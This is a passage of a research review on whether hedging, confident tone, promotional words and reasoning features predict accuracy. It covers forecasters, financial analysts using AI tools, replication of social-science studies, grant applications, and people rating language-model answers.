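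The team also trained programs to tell the best forecasters from the worst by their text alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 500 people in each group, a program using single words and word pairs reached 69.2%, and the language model BERT reached 69.7%. BERT's accuracy rose to 74.5% with 100 people in each group and fell to 65.1% with 1,000, where many people are close to average. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" were associated with better forecasters, and "it will be" with worse ones. Most people had made only about ten forecasts, so the ranking is partly luck, which limits how well any program could do.

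A harder test used only each person's first explanation. Of the 100 people BERT ranked highest, 67 were in the better half of forecasters overall, compared with 62 of the 100 ranked highest by the Brier score of their first forecast. The comparison somewhat favors the text, because a single forecast's score depends heavily on chance, and the study does not show that text would beat a longer track record. But text can be assessed immediately, before the outcome needed to calculate a Brier score is known.

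The second dataset consisted of 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts forecast companies' earnings per share. Zong and colleagues measured each error against the analyst's own average, so they were comparing each analyst's better forecasts with their worse ones. The analysts' accurate notes contained fewer uncertain sentences than their inaccurate ones, whereas good forecasters on the website had expressed more uncertainty than bad ones. BERT correctly classified 64% to 71% of notes as accurate or inaccurate, depending on how many notes the team included, while a program using only the team's chosen linguistic features managed 55% to 59%.

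The team suggests that skilled people generally hedge more than others, but that each person hedges more when they are likely to be wrong. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true.

| | Right when hedged | Right when not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Careless forecaster | 5 of 10 (50%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Both together | 45 of 60 (75%) | 99 of 140 (71%) |

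Each forecaster is right less often when hedging, but hedged forecasts are right more often overall because the careful forecaster wrote most of them. An editor or investor who knows an author's habits can treat an unusual hedge as a warning. Someone comparing two authors without knowing their habits can't read hedges this way, and might be wrong to prefer the one who hedges less.

The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. Among the 19 analysts, those who expressed more uncertainty had smaller average errors, but the correlation was only −0.24, which could easily arise by chance in so small a group. The two datasets also differ in more than the type of comparison, since one covers volunteers estimating probabilities of political events and the other covers professionals estimating company earnings.

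The analysts' inaccurate notes also contained more negative words, but the reason may be the companies' condition more than the analysts' skill. Zong and colleagues divided each error by the company's actual earnings, so the error can look very large when a company barely breaks even. One analyst forecast $1.63 per share for a company that lost one cent, an error of 164 times the actual figure. Analysts use more negative words about companies in trouble, and those companies are probably more likely to have earnings near zero. If so, the negative words are a sign that the forecast was difficult to make, and an investor could reasonably trust it less without thinking any worse of the analyst.

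### Comparison classes and opposing arguments

Features of a forecaster's reasoning may be better signs of skill than tone or hedging. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked mainly at two such features. The first is the use of a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often an event usually happens. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile within about three months, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention. Another noted that the last known launch had been in 2017, which gives a rough idea of how often launches happen but could mislead if circumstances had changed.

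The second feature, dialectical complexity, is how much a writer weighs opposing considerations. The team contrasts it with elaborative complexity, in which a writer adds reasons for the same side. They describe the difference as more "howevers" versus more "moreovers". Since forecasters of world events are more often overconfident than underconfident, the team expected only dialectical complexity to help.

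An existing program scored both kinds of complexity. To detect comparison classes, the team trained a classifier on 200 explanations, half of which used one. The team applied both tools to two sets of forecasts from tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One set came from 485 online workers in 2019. The other came from the Good Judgment Project of 2010–2015 and contained 1,948 yearly records, with some people appearing in more than one year. The table shows how strongly each feature correlated with accuracy.

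| Feature | Online workers, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Longer explanations also tended to come from better forecasters, with a correlation of 0.12 among the online workers. Comparison classes and dialectical complexity were significantly better indicators than length in both sets, but tentative words and elaborative complexity (0.11 among the online workers) were not.

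The reasoning features therefore look more dependable than hedging, although hedging did almost as well among the online workers. The reasoning features' advantage over tone is less certain, because Karvetski and colleagues do not report a test of positive and negative wording. The Good Judgment Open study allows a rough comparison, with 500 people in each group. Features such as uncertainty, quotation and attention to the past identified the better forecasters 65.5% of the time, compared with 59.3% for emotion, readability and parts of speech together. The program that used all the words and word pairs did better than either set, so the researchers' chosen features miss some of the useful information in the text.

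None of these signals is strong enough to judge an individual forecaster. Even the correlation of 0.32 corresponds to only about 10% of the variation in accuracy. The reasoning features are also more superficial than they sound, because the classifier detects words such as "year", "last" and "average" without testing whether the comparison is apt. A forecaster who knew this could raise the score by adding irrelevant statistics.

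Still, the classifier's scores correlated more strongly with accuracy than the forecasters' own reports did. In the project's last year, forecasters could tick a box to say that they had considered a comparison class. The correlation with accuracy was 0.15 for these ticks and 0.33 for the classifier's scores. People may tick such a box out of habit, or remember their reasoning as more systematic than it was.

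The Good Judgment Project also ran experiments that help to separate hedging from skill. It randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, including how to choose comparison classes and avoid overconfidence. Training improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations and increased the use of comparison classes, but it reduced tentative words by about 0.4 percentage points, from a little over 5% of the text. Working in teams improved accuracy more, by 0.18 standard deviations, and slightly increased tentative words. Forecasters can apparently improve while hedging either less or more, so an organisation that wants better forecasts would gain more from teaching the reasoning than from demanding a cautious style.

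### Broader reports with AI assistance

If good forecasters consult more evidence, a tool that finds evidence quickly ought to help. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examines what happened after the financial data company FactSet introduced Mercury in December 2023. Mercury uses language models to answer questions using FactSet's databases and to produce charts and presentations. The study covers 46,853 pairs of reports and companies from January 2022 to October 2024.

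They could not observe who used Mercury, so they relied on whether a report cited FactSet as a source. They compared the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that did not, accounting for differences between analysts, companies and dates. The results therefore describe exposure to a platform that had gained AI features. Some analysts who cited FactSet may never have used Mercury, and others may have used a different AI tool. Analysts also chose whether to cite FactSet, and the share of reports citing it rose from about 25% to nearly 50%.

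The FactSet reports improved by several measures relative to the comparison group. They drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods, according to counts by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement, and the text did not become detectably more repetitive or harder to read.

The accuracy of their earnings forecasts, relative to other analysts covering the same company, fell by 0.157 standard deviations. The positive and negative signals in their reports also became more mixed. GPT-4o-mini had labelled each piece of evidence as implying higher earnings, lower earnings or neither, and these labels now varied more within a report. Reports with more mixed signals tended to have less accurate forecasts.

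But the mixed signals alone can explain very little of the decline. The measure of disagreement rose by 0.016, and each additional unit went with a drop of 0.256 in accuracy. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 0.004, less than 3% of the total. The labels are imprecise, so the true contribution could be larger, but it probably doesn't account for most of the decline. A report that includes real evidence on both sides will contain mixed signals, so they are not a fault.

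Xue and colleagues argue that the main problem was a shortage of attention. AI supplied more material, but people still had to check it and turn it into a single forecast. The loss of accuracy was concentrated among busier analysts. Accuracy fell by 0.174 standard deviations among those who followed many companies and did not change significantly among those who followed few. Analysts in small teams and those revising several forecasts on the same day also did worse. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is moderate. Only the difference by number of companies passed the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make the threshold easier to pass.

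They also trained a machine learning model to forecast earnings from the reports' signals, the companies' past figures and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall for the FactSet reports after Mercury arrived, which suggests the available information had not become worse. However, the model learned partly from later data that analysts could not have had. It also received only summaries, such as the number of positive and negative signals, so a false claim that misled an analyst might not have affected it.

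The team also tested whether AI errors had made the evidence less reliable. Positive and negative signals in the FactSet reports still predicted changes in earnings, with no significant deterioration. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial deterioration, so AI errors remain a possible explanation. A third possibility was that analysts were publishing faster and checking less. The decline was no greater in reports published soon after an earnings announcement, which is evidence against haste as the main cause.

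After Mercury arrived, trading rose less around the publication of the FactSet reports, by about a fifth of the average, so the broader reports do not seem to have impressed investors more. Investors may have noticed that the forecasts were less useful, or they may have found the longer list of considerations harder to act on.

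## Research articles whose wording was compared with replication results

Replicating a study means repeating it with new participants or data to see whether the result appears again. The outcome is a more independent criterion than a reader's rating, but still a rough one. A replication can fail because the original finding was false, because the second team did something differently, or by chance. The success rate also depends on how researchers define success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 articles. By the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the original pattern, 55% succeeded. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates between 29% and 75%.

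### Predicting replication from the text

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, asked whether an article's language predicts that its finding will replicate. They collected 299 replications of studies in psychology and behavioural economics. The replicating teams did not include the original authors and had filed their plans in advance (preregistration). Forty-two percent of the replications succeeded.

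The researchers described each text in two ways. The first used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of 100 numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. A program learned these from 2,420 other articles, and the researchers averaged them over all the words in each text. Embeddings capture a lot of information, but people can't tell what it is by looking at the numbers. The second used features that people can interpret, namely the word categories of LIWC, a readability formula and a measure of how closely the text follows the typical arc of a story.

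They compared the text with a large set of other facts, which they call metadata. These included the discipline, keywords and year; the number, gender and seniority of the authors; the citation count; the number and type of participants; and the reported effect size and p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). The metadata also included which project ran the replication and whether the original authors had advised it.

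The main model was a ridge regression, which shrinks feature weights to reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns when there are many features and few studies. The team trained it on 80% of the studies and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for 10,000 random splits and keeping studies from the same article on the same side of each split. The table shows the average AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn study that replicated above one that did not.

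| Information given to the model | Text of the replicated study | Whole article | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Word embeddings only | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.646 |
| Metadata and all text features | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.666 |

The text alone predicted replication about as well as the metadata alone, but adding the text to the metadata raised the score by only 0.029, which means the model would put about three more of every 100 pairs of studies in the right order. Much of the useful information in the text is apparently also in the metadata. The text of the replicated study improved the prediction in 70% of the splits. This is moderate evidence, because the 10,000 splits all reuse the same 299 studies and are not separate tests.

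Herzenstein and colleagues also trained the model on articles published before 2012 and tested it on 63 studies from later articles. Adding the text raised the AUROC from 0.673 to 0.820. This test is closer to how a reader would use such a model, since readers judge new articles by their experience of old ones. But the result comes from a single split with a small test set, so the true gain could be much smaller.

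### Confident and positive wording

To find out which features mattered, the team tested them one at a time while controlling for the metadata. They also ran a lasso regression, which drops the least useful features. The table gives some of the results from the individual tests. A positive coefficient means the words were more common in studies that replicated.

| LIWC category | Frequent words in these articles | Coefficient (standard error) |
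|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | each, more, all | 0.47 (0.17) |
| Prepositions | of, in, to | 0.36 (0.17) |
| Certainty | all, positive, completed, total, accuracy | 0.30 (0.15) |
| Positive emotions | positive, value, greater, strong | −0.43 (0.18) |
| Third-person plural | they, them, themselves | −0.29 (0.17) |
| First-person plural | we, our, us | −0.29 (0.17) |

Herzenstein and colleagues conclude that replicable studies are written in a detailed and confident way, while non-replicable ones rely on positivity and "clout", LIWC's term for the language of status. Certainty, positivity and clout can all make an author sound assured. If the conclusion is right, a program that added them into a single assurance score would lose much of the information, because certainty is associated with replication and the other two with non-replication.

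The part of this conclusion about detail has the best support, since quantifiers gave the clearest result and an index of abstract wording was also associated with failure to replicate. Positivity has the next best support. Four related word categories tended to go with failure, but they share words such as "positive" and "better", and only one was significant at the usual 5% level.

The evidence on confidence is weaker because the certainty category contains few of the words people use to sound sure. "Accuracy" often refers to something a psychologist measured. "Positive" belongs to both the certainty and the positive emotions categories, so the same word counts for and against an article. The evidence on clout is weakest because the team inferred it mostly from plural pronouns. None of these passed the 5% threshold, and "they" may often refer to the participants. Some of the results could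 also be flukes. Six word categories passed the threshold, but the team considered about 60 features, so around three would be expected to pass by chance.

### Do authors of weak studies try harder to persuade?

Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors sense which findings are weak and, knowingly or not, compensate with more persuasive writing. If so, scientists who invent their data should write especially positively. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others from the same journals and years, nearly all matched on topic as well, and found that the fraudulent papers used fewer positive words. They were also more abstract, like the non-replicable studies, so lack of detail seems to be a more dependable warning sign than enthusiasm. The comparison is indirect, because most failed replications do not involve fraud and Markowitz studied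 biomedical papers. Fraudsters may also tone down their writing to avoid attention.

Differences between fields could explain some of the pattern. The controls for discipline and keywords reduce this concern, and the results for psychology alone were similar, with the AUROC rising from 0.686 to 0.717. But some of the words linked to replication clearly reflect a study's subject. Words about anxiety and physical feeling were associated with failure to replicate, and leisure words such as "music" and "games" with success. These words are hard to see as signs of an author's confidence. They suggest that the keywords, which the team had to cut down for this analysis, did not fully capture what the studies were about. Some positive words may also reflect the subject.

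Journal style is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the listed controls do not include the journal. A journal that prefers short reports of surprising findings could publish articles that are both less detailed and less likely to replicate, even if no author tried to persuade anyone. Controlling for the replication project removes part of this problem, since one project covered only Nature and Science, but Markowitz's matching by journal is a better solution.

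Editing could make an article's wording more or less informative about whether its results replicate. Copy editors may make it less informative by removing traces of the author's attitude. The abstracts, whose style many journals prescribe, added no information beyond the metadata, although they are also much shorter than the other texts. A demanding reviewer, however, might ask for both more detail and better evidence, and the detail would then reflect the quality of the review.

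About a third of the replications came from outside the large projects, and researchers may choose to repeat a study because it is famous or because they doubt it. If enthusiastic articles attract replicators mainly when their claims look implausible, positive wording would be associated with failed replication in this sample even if it were not in the literature as a whole.

The team tried to hold most of these factors constant by looking at six articles in which one study had replicated and another had not. Of 62 text features, 26 differed at least moderately between the two studies, and 20 of those differed in the same direction as in the main analysis. With only six pairs, random variation could easily produce that many differences. The studies that replicated also had lower p-values and larger effects, so their authors may have been describing stronger results rather than revealing a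 private hunch.

Schmalz, Breuer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Let's talk about language* that language can itself make research harder to replicate, which is a different reason why vague writing might go with failed replications. If a hypothesis is ambiguous, a second team may test something else without realising it. A vague hypothesis also lets the original researchers choose among many analyses, which makes a false positive more likely. Translation creates further problems. If a reading programme helps English-speaking children with dyslexia but fails in German, the original result may have been false, or the programme may just not suit German spelling.

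Their article is a comment and does not test any of this on a sample of texts. It explains the result for detail without assuming that authors try to mislead anyone, but it does not explain why positive words would be associated with failed replication. Persuasion could explain that association, but so could topic, journal style and selection.

### Other attempts to predict replication

Earlier researchers had trained programs on the text of articles. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”*, the social scientist Brian Uzzi says that the text predicted replication better than the numbers, which were "basically uncorrelated with replication". The University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research* reports that he and two colleagues later applied a text-based model to more than 14,000 psychology papers.

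Critics replied that such models were not ready for important decisions. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* points to the small number of replications available for training, the variety of research and the incentive to game any system that affects decisions. Gaming is an especially serious problem when a model relies on wording, because an author could quickly add quantifiers and delete "strong" without improving the study.

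Later results have been mixed. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems, none of which could separate replicable from non-replicable claims. In the same research programme, people scored 76% to 78% at best, according to a blog post by the journalist Jones (2026).

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation, then ran a public competition in three rounds, in which programs estimated the chance that research claims would replicate. Predictions were judged by Brier score, where lower is better and giving every claim a 50% chance scores 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of 10 teams beat this score in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the third round, 61% of the claims that the programs rated highest replicated, compared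 with 29% of those they rated lowest. That difference would be useful, but it rests on only 41 claims about health behaviour. The teams also received p-values and effect sizes where these were available, so the competition does not show how much wording contributed.

### Judging a single article

Even if every coefficient is right, positive wording should only slightly change a reader's estimate of an article's chance of replicating. The coefficients have similar standard errors, which suggests that they refer to a change of one standard deviation. If so, an article with one standard deviation more positive-emotion words than average has about a 32% chance of replicating instead of 42%. Because the coefficient is uncertain, the 32% could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%.

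An article's reported statistics can be more informative than its wording. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has only a one-in-four chance of remaining significant in a replication of the same size. When the p-value and sample size are available, it makes sense to check them first. Vague wording is still a good reason to ask what the authors left out, as Herzenstein and colleagues advise reviewers to do.

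Accusing an author of fraud because of their style would be much worse. Markowitz's model, which used LIWC categories, correctly flagged 75% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of the others. If 1% of papers were fraudulent, only about 2% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent.

### Promotional words in grant applications

Promotional language may be a better sign of quality in documents that propose research than in those that report it. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted uses of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "groundbreaking", in applications to three funders. The largest set contained 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, of which 16.8% won funding. In that set, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for applications with the least promotional language to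 21% for those with the most, after controlling for the applicant's record and other features of the text.

Promotional words were also associated with two measures of merit. Applications that used more of them cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, which the team used as a measure of novelty. Funded projects with more promotional applications led to papers in journals with higher citation rates. Neither measure shows that the findings were true. Novel and widely cited findings can also be less likely to replicate, so promotional words could be associated with both merit as Peng and colleagues measured it and the replication failures that Herzenstein and colleagues studied. The novelty score had no significant association with funding, so there is no clear evidence that funders rewarded novelty itself.

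Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms and found that a sentiment classifier scored the new versions as less positive. This result is almost true by definition, and it does not show that the words sway reviewers, because no reviewer read the altered applications. The words also partly reflect who is writing. Healio's *Women less likely to use promotional language in research grant applications* (2024) reports a study of medical grant applications in which men and younger applicants used more of them, so a funder that treated them as a sign of merit could disadvantage women. Peng and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to articles, which present evidence rather than ambitions.

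### Articles written with AI assistance

Nearly all the articles in Herzenstein and colleagues' sample must predate ChatGPT, and none of the studies described here compared the wording of AI-assisted articles with replication results. The closest, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared wording with publication instead. It analysed articles posted online before peer review and used a detector to identify abstracts probably written with AI. More complex and more promotional writing was associated with a lower chance of publication in the AI-assisted articles, but a higher chance in the others. Complexity was related to reviewers' scores in the same way across 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

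Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often hides weak research. This is plausible because authors can now produce such language with little skill or effort. But reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked papers down for it, so the reversal may partly reflect their dislike of AI writing. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is "not simply a marker of lower-quality" scholarship.

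Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study in which proposals that relied more on AI were more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health and to lead to published papers. Few of those papers became influential. The proposals were also less original, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The link that Peng and colleagues found between promotional words and novelty may not hold for proposals written with AI, because the Novo Nordisk applications they studied dated from 2015 to 2022.

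## Assertive answers and the people who rate them

Developers often ask people to rate a language model's answers, and they use the ratings to measure quality and to train new models. The wording of an answer can directly affect its rating, so the ratings are not an independent measure of quality. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing the ratings with a separate check of the facts.

### Factual errors that raters missed

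In an early comparison of this kind, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. In a first experiment with 900 texts, one group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other error. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they are harder to spot than a refusal.

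The crowdworkers also seem to have let their overall impression affect their judgement of the facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. Such a text is irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told the crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these texts.

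The second experiment tested whether an assertive style also affects how people judge the facts. Five models wrote 1,500 texts, most of them under hidden instructions that changed the style. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, rated quality and rated how assertive and complex the texts were. The researchers then checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

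| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The pattern was similar for texts that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed what the article reported. Complex language did not clearly affect how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

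Assertive wording probably did hide errors from the crowdworkers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and could be small. The 300 texts were split among five versions, about 60 each, and the researchers' percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. Counts this small could differ by chance, so the authoritative texts may not really have been less accurate. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers was 17 percentage points wider for authoritative texts than for cautious ones, but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 2 to 32 points.

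The researchers' own count is also an imperfect standard. They designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers had little chance to do well. The researchers asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but paid them £0.60 for each pair of texts. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. The researchers also combined several people's marks by majority, so an error that only one person noticed usually did not count.

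A more basic problem is that the hidden instructions changed the content as well as the tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Even without the refusals, the cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims that could be wrong. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, Cohere's model Command 52B normally gave one. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it did not know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Anyone who marked that answer down was responding to its content, so the experiment does not cleanly test the influence of tone.

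The same problem affects the paper's best-known number, a correlation of 0.68 between a text's assertiveness and its overall quality rating, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The question about assertiveness was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a reader may well find a text persuasive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether assertiveness raises the rating or good texts just seem more assertive. The correlation therefore does not show how much a developer could gain by changing tone alone.

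### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists had long before studied a similar effect in human advisers called the confidence heuristic, the tendency to take an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident.

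Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although both advisers were right about the same number of stocks. The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. The two-thirds figure comes from Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the work that mentions 24 stocks.

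A hypothetical case shows why this preference is a mistake. Suppose two advisers each correctly predict whether 16 of the 24 stocks will rise or fall, but one is always 65% sure and the other is always 90% sure. Their Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.28. Although both were right equally often, the second adviser scored worse than someone who gave every stock a 50% chance, which would score 0.25.

The heuristic can be sensible in everyday life. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) describe a fuller version, in which people are confident when they know they are right and their confidence persuades others. If the first part holds, following the more confident person usually leads to the better answer. It is less likely to hold for someone who profits from being believed, such as an adviser paid on commission. It may also fail for language models, since Ghafouri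 and colleagues found that a model's assertiveness can differ widely from its stated confidence.

Confidence can also hurt an adviser whose mistakes come to light. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in two experiments that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one case, summarized by the British Psychological Society, people at first believed the confident witness to a car accident more than the unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people presume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match.

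These findings seem to conflict with the students' preference for the overconfident adviser. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the results differed because some advice was easier to check. Their participants guessed people's weight from photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guess. The fictional advisers were either about 95% or 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong by at least about 20 pounds.

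In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Confident advisers received higher credibility ratings than unconfident ones when both were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but lower ratings when both were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). The participants evidently noticed how well the advisers' confidence matched their accuracy, and did not reward confidence for its own sake.

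The second experiment, with 377 people, varied access to this feedback. One group received it free, another received none, and the third group could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect guess earned two tickets. The table shows how far, on average, participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
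|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The confident adviser was much more persuasive when people could not check the advice or had to pay to do so. Confidence also discouraged checking. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. People who bought feedback followed confident and unconfident advisers to the same extent, but confidence had a large effect on those who did not buy it. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose whether to buy, and the buyers may have been more careful anyway.

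A crowdworker who rates a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the people who had to pay. The crowdworker can look up the facts online, but that takes time they could spend on the next paid task. An ordinary user may never learn that an answer was wrong. Assertive errors should therefore lower a model's ratings less when raters have less time to check.

Some people may resist the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where high certainty was possible. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, the students who most enjoyed effortful thinking were, if anything, more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. These results do not directly contradict each other, because people who enjoy thinking do not necessarily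 reflect before answering. But they suggest that a developer cannot solve the problem just by recruiting people who like to think.

### Confident tone in flawed explanations

A later experiment separated tone from content much better than hidden instructions can. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture, a short text and a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote step-by-step explanations for the verdicts. The researchers left some explanations sound and edited others to omit an important step, contradict themselves or invent a detail.

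Independently of these edits, they changed individual words to give each explanation one of three tones. The hedged tone used terms such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident tone used terms such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one explanation and said whether it contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

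| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone cut the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone, after adjusting for error type and scenario. The difference between the hedged and neutral tones was small enough to be due to chance. Hedging an explanation may therefore do little to make readers more alert, even though stating it confidently makes them less alert.

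Park and colleagues describe the first column as error detection, but it seems to include the sound explanations. Participants reported an error in 15.5% of sound explanations, 39.4% of those with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The average of all four is 48%, close to the figures in the table, while the average of the three flawed types is 58%. Some of the drop under a confident tone could therefore be a drop in false alarms. False alarms are unlikely to account for all of it, because the effect was largest for omissions, which are real errors.

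The researchers conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny but leaves trust and agreement largely unchanged. With 800 participants, the experiment was probably too small to establish the second claim. Participants who missed an error in a flawed explanation rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, compared with 1.99 for those who noticed one. If missing an error accounts for that whole difference, a tone that makes an additional 10% of people miss one should raise average trust by only about 0.11 points, an effect that would be easy to overlook in a sample this size. The observed rise from the hedged to the confident tone was 0.14 points.

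These results fit the weight-guessing experiment, where confidence also made people check less. The results may not fully apply to factual answers. People can disagree about a moral verdict without either side making a mistake, and some participants may have thought an omitted step was too obvious to mention. Each participant was also asked directly about errors, which probably made them more careful than a typical user.

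### Reliance on models in four languages

Readers' reactions to hedges also depend on how common hedges are in their language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced proficiency. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

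The participants never saw the answers, so they could not react to differences in content. This makes tone easier to isolate than in the experiment with hidden instructions, but people rarely decide whether to trust an answer before reading it.

The researchers also had models answer multiple-choice questions with an epistemic marker in each reply, and measured how often strongly worded replies were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on, and called the product the overreliance risk. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

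| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded reply was wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The risk figures are rough. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from a different test covering 57 subjects. Multiplying them also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, which would be false if they recognised some of the wrong answers.

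Whether people "overrely" on models, as the title claims, also depends on which model they are using. GPT-4o was right in 89% of its strongly worded English replies, so relying on two thirds of them was hardly reckless. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded replies in English and 70% in Japanese, so the same level of reliance on it would be a serious mistake. Participants knew only that they were dealing with an AI agent, so they could not adjust their reliance to the model. Newer models may well make fewer errors, which would lower the risk even if people read the wording in the same way.

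People tended to rely even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones. A model can therefore gain a reader's confidence just by leaving out hedges. A developer who tried to reduce overreliance by removing only words like "definitely" would probably achieve very little.

GPT-4o used weak markers in 59% of its Japanese replies, whereas 96% of its English replies had moderate or strong ones. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, because the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a reply in Japanese than on one in English, whether it was hedged or strongly worded.

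Readers may be right to discount hedges in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier linguistic work that found Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". Readers learn little about a particular claim from a phrase that accompanies most claims. A developer who wants readers to notice real doubt in Japanese may need a more explicit signal, such as a percentage or advice to check the answer.

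### How rating bias can enter training

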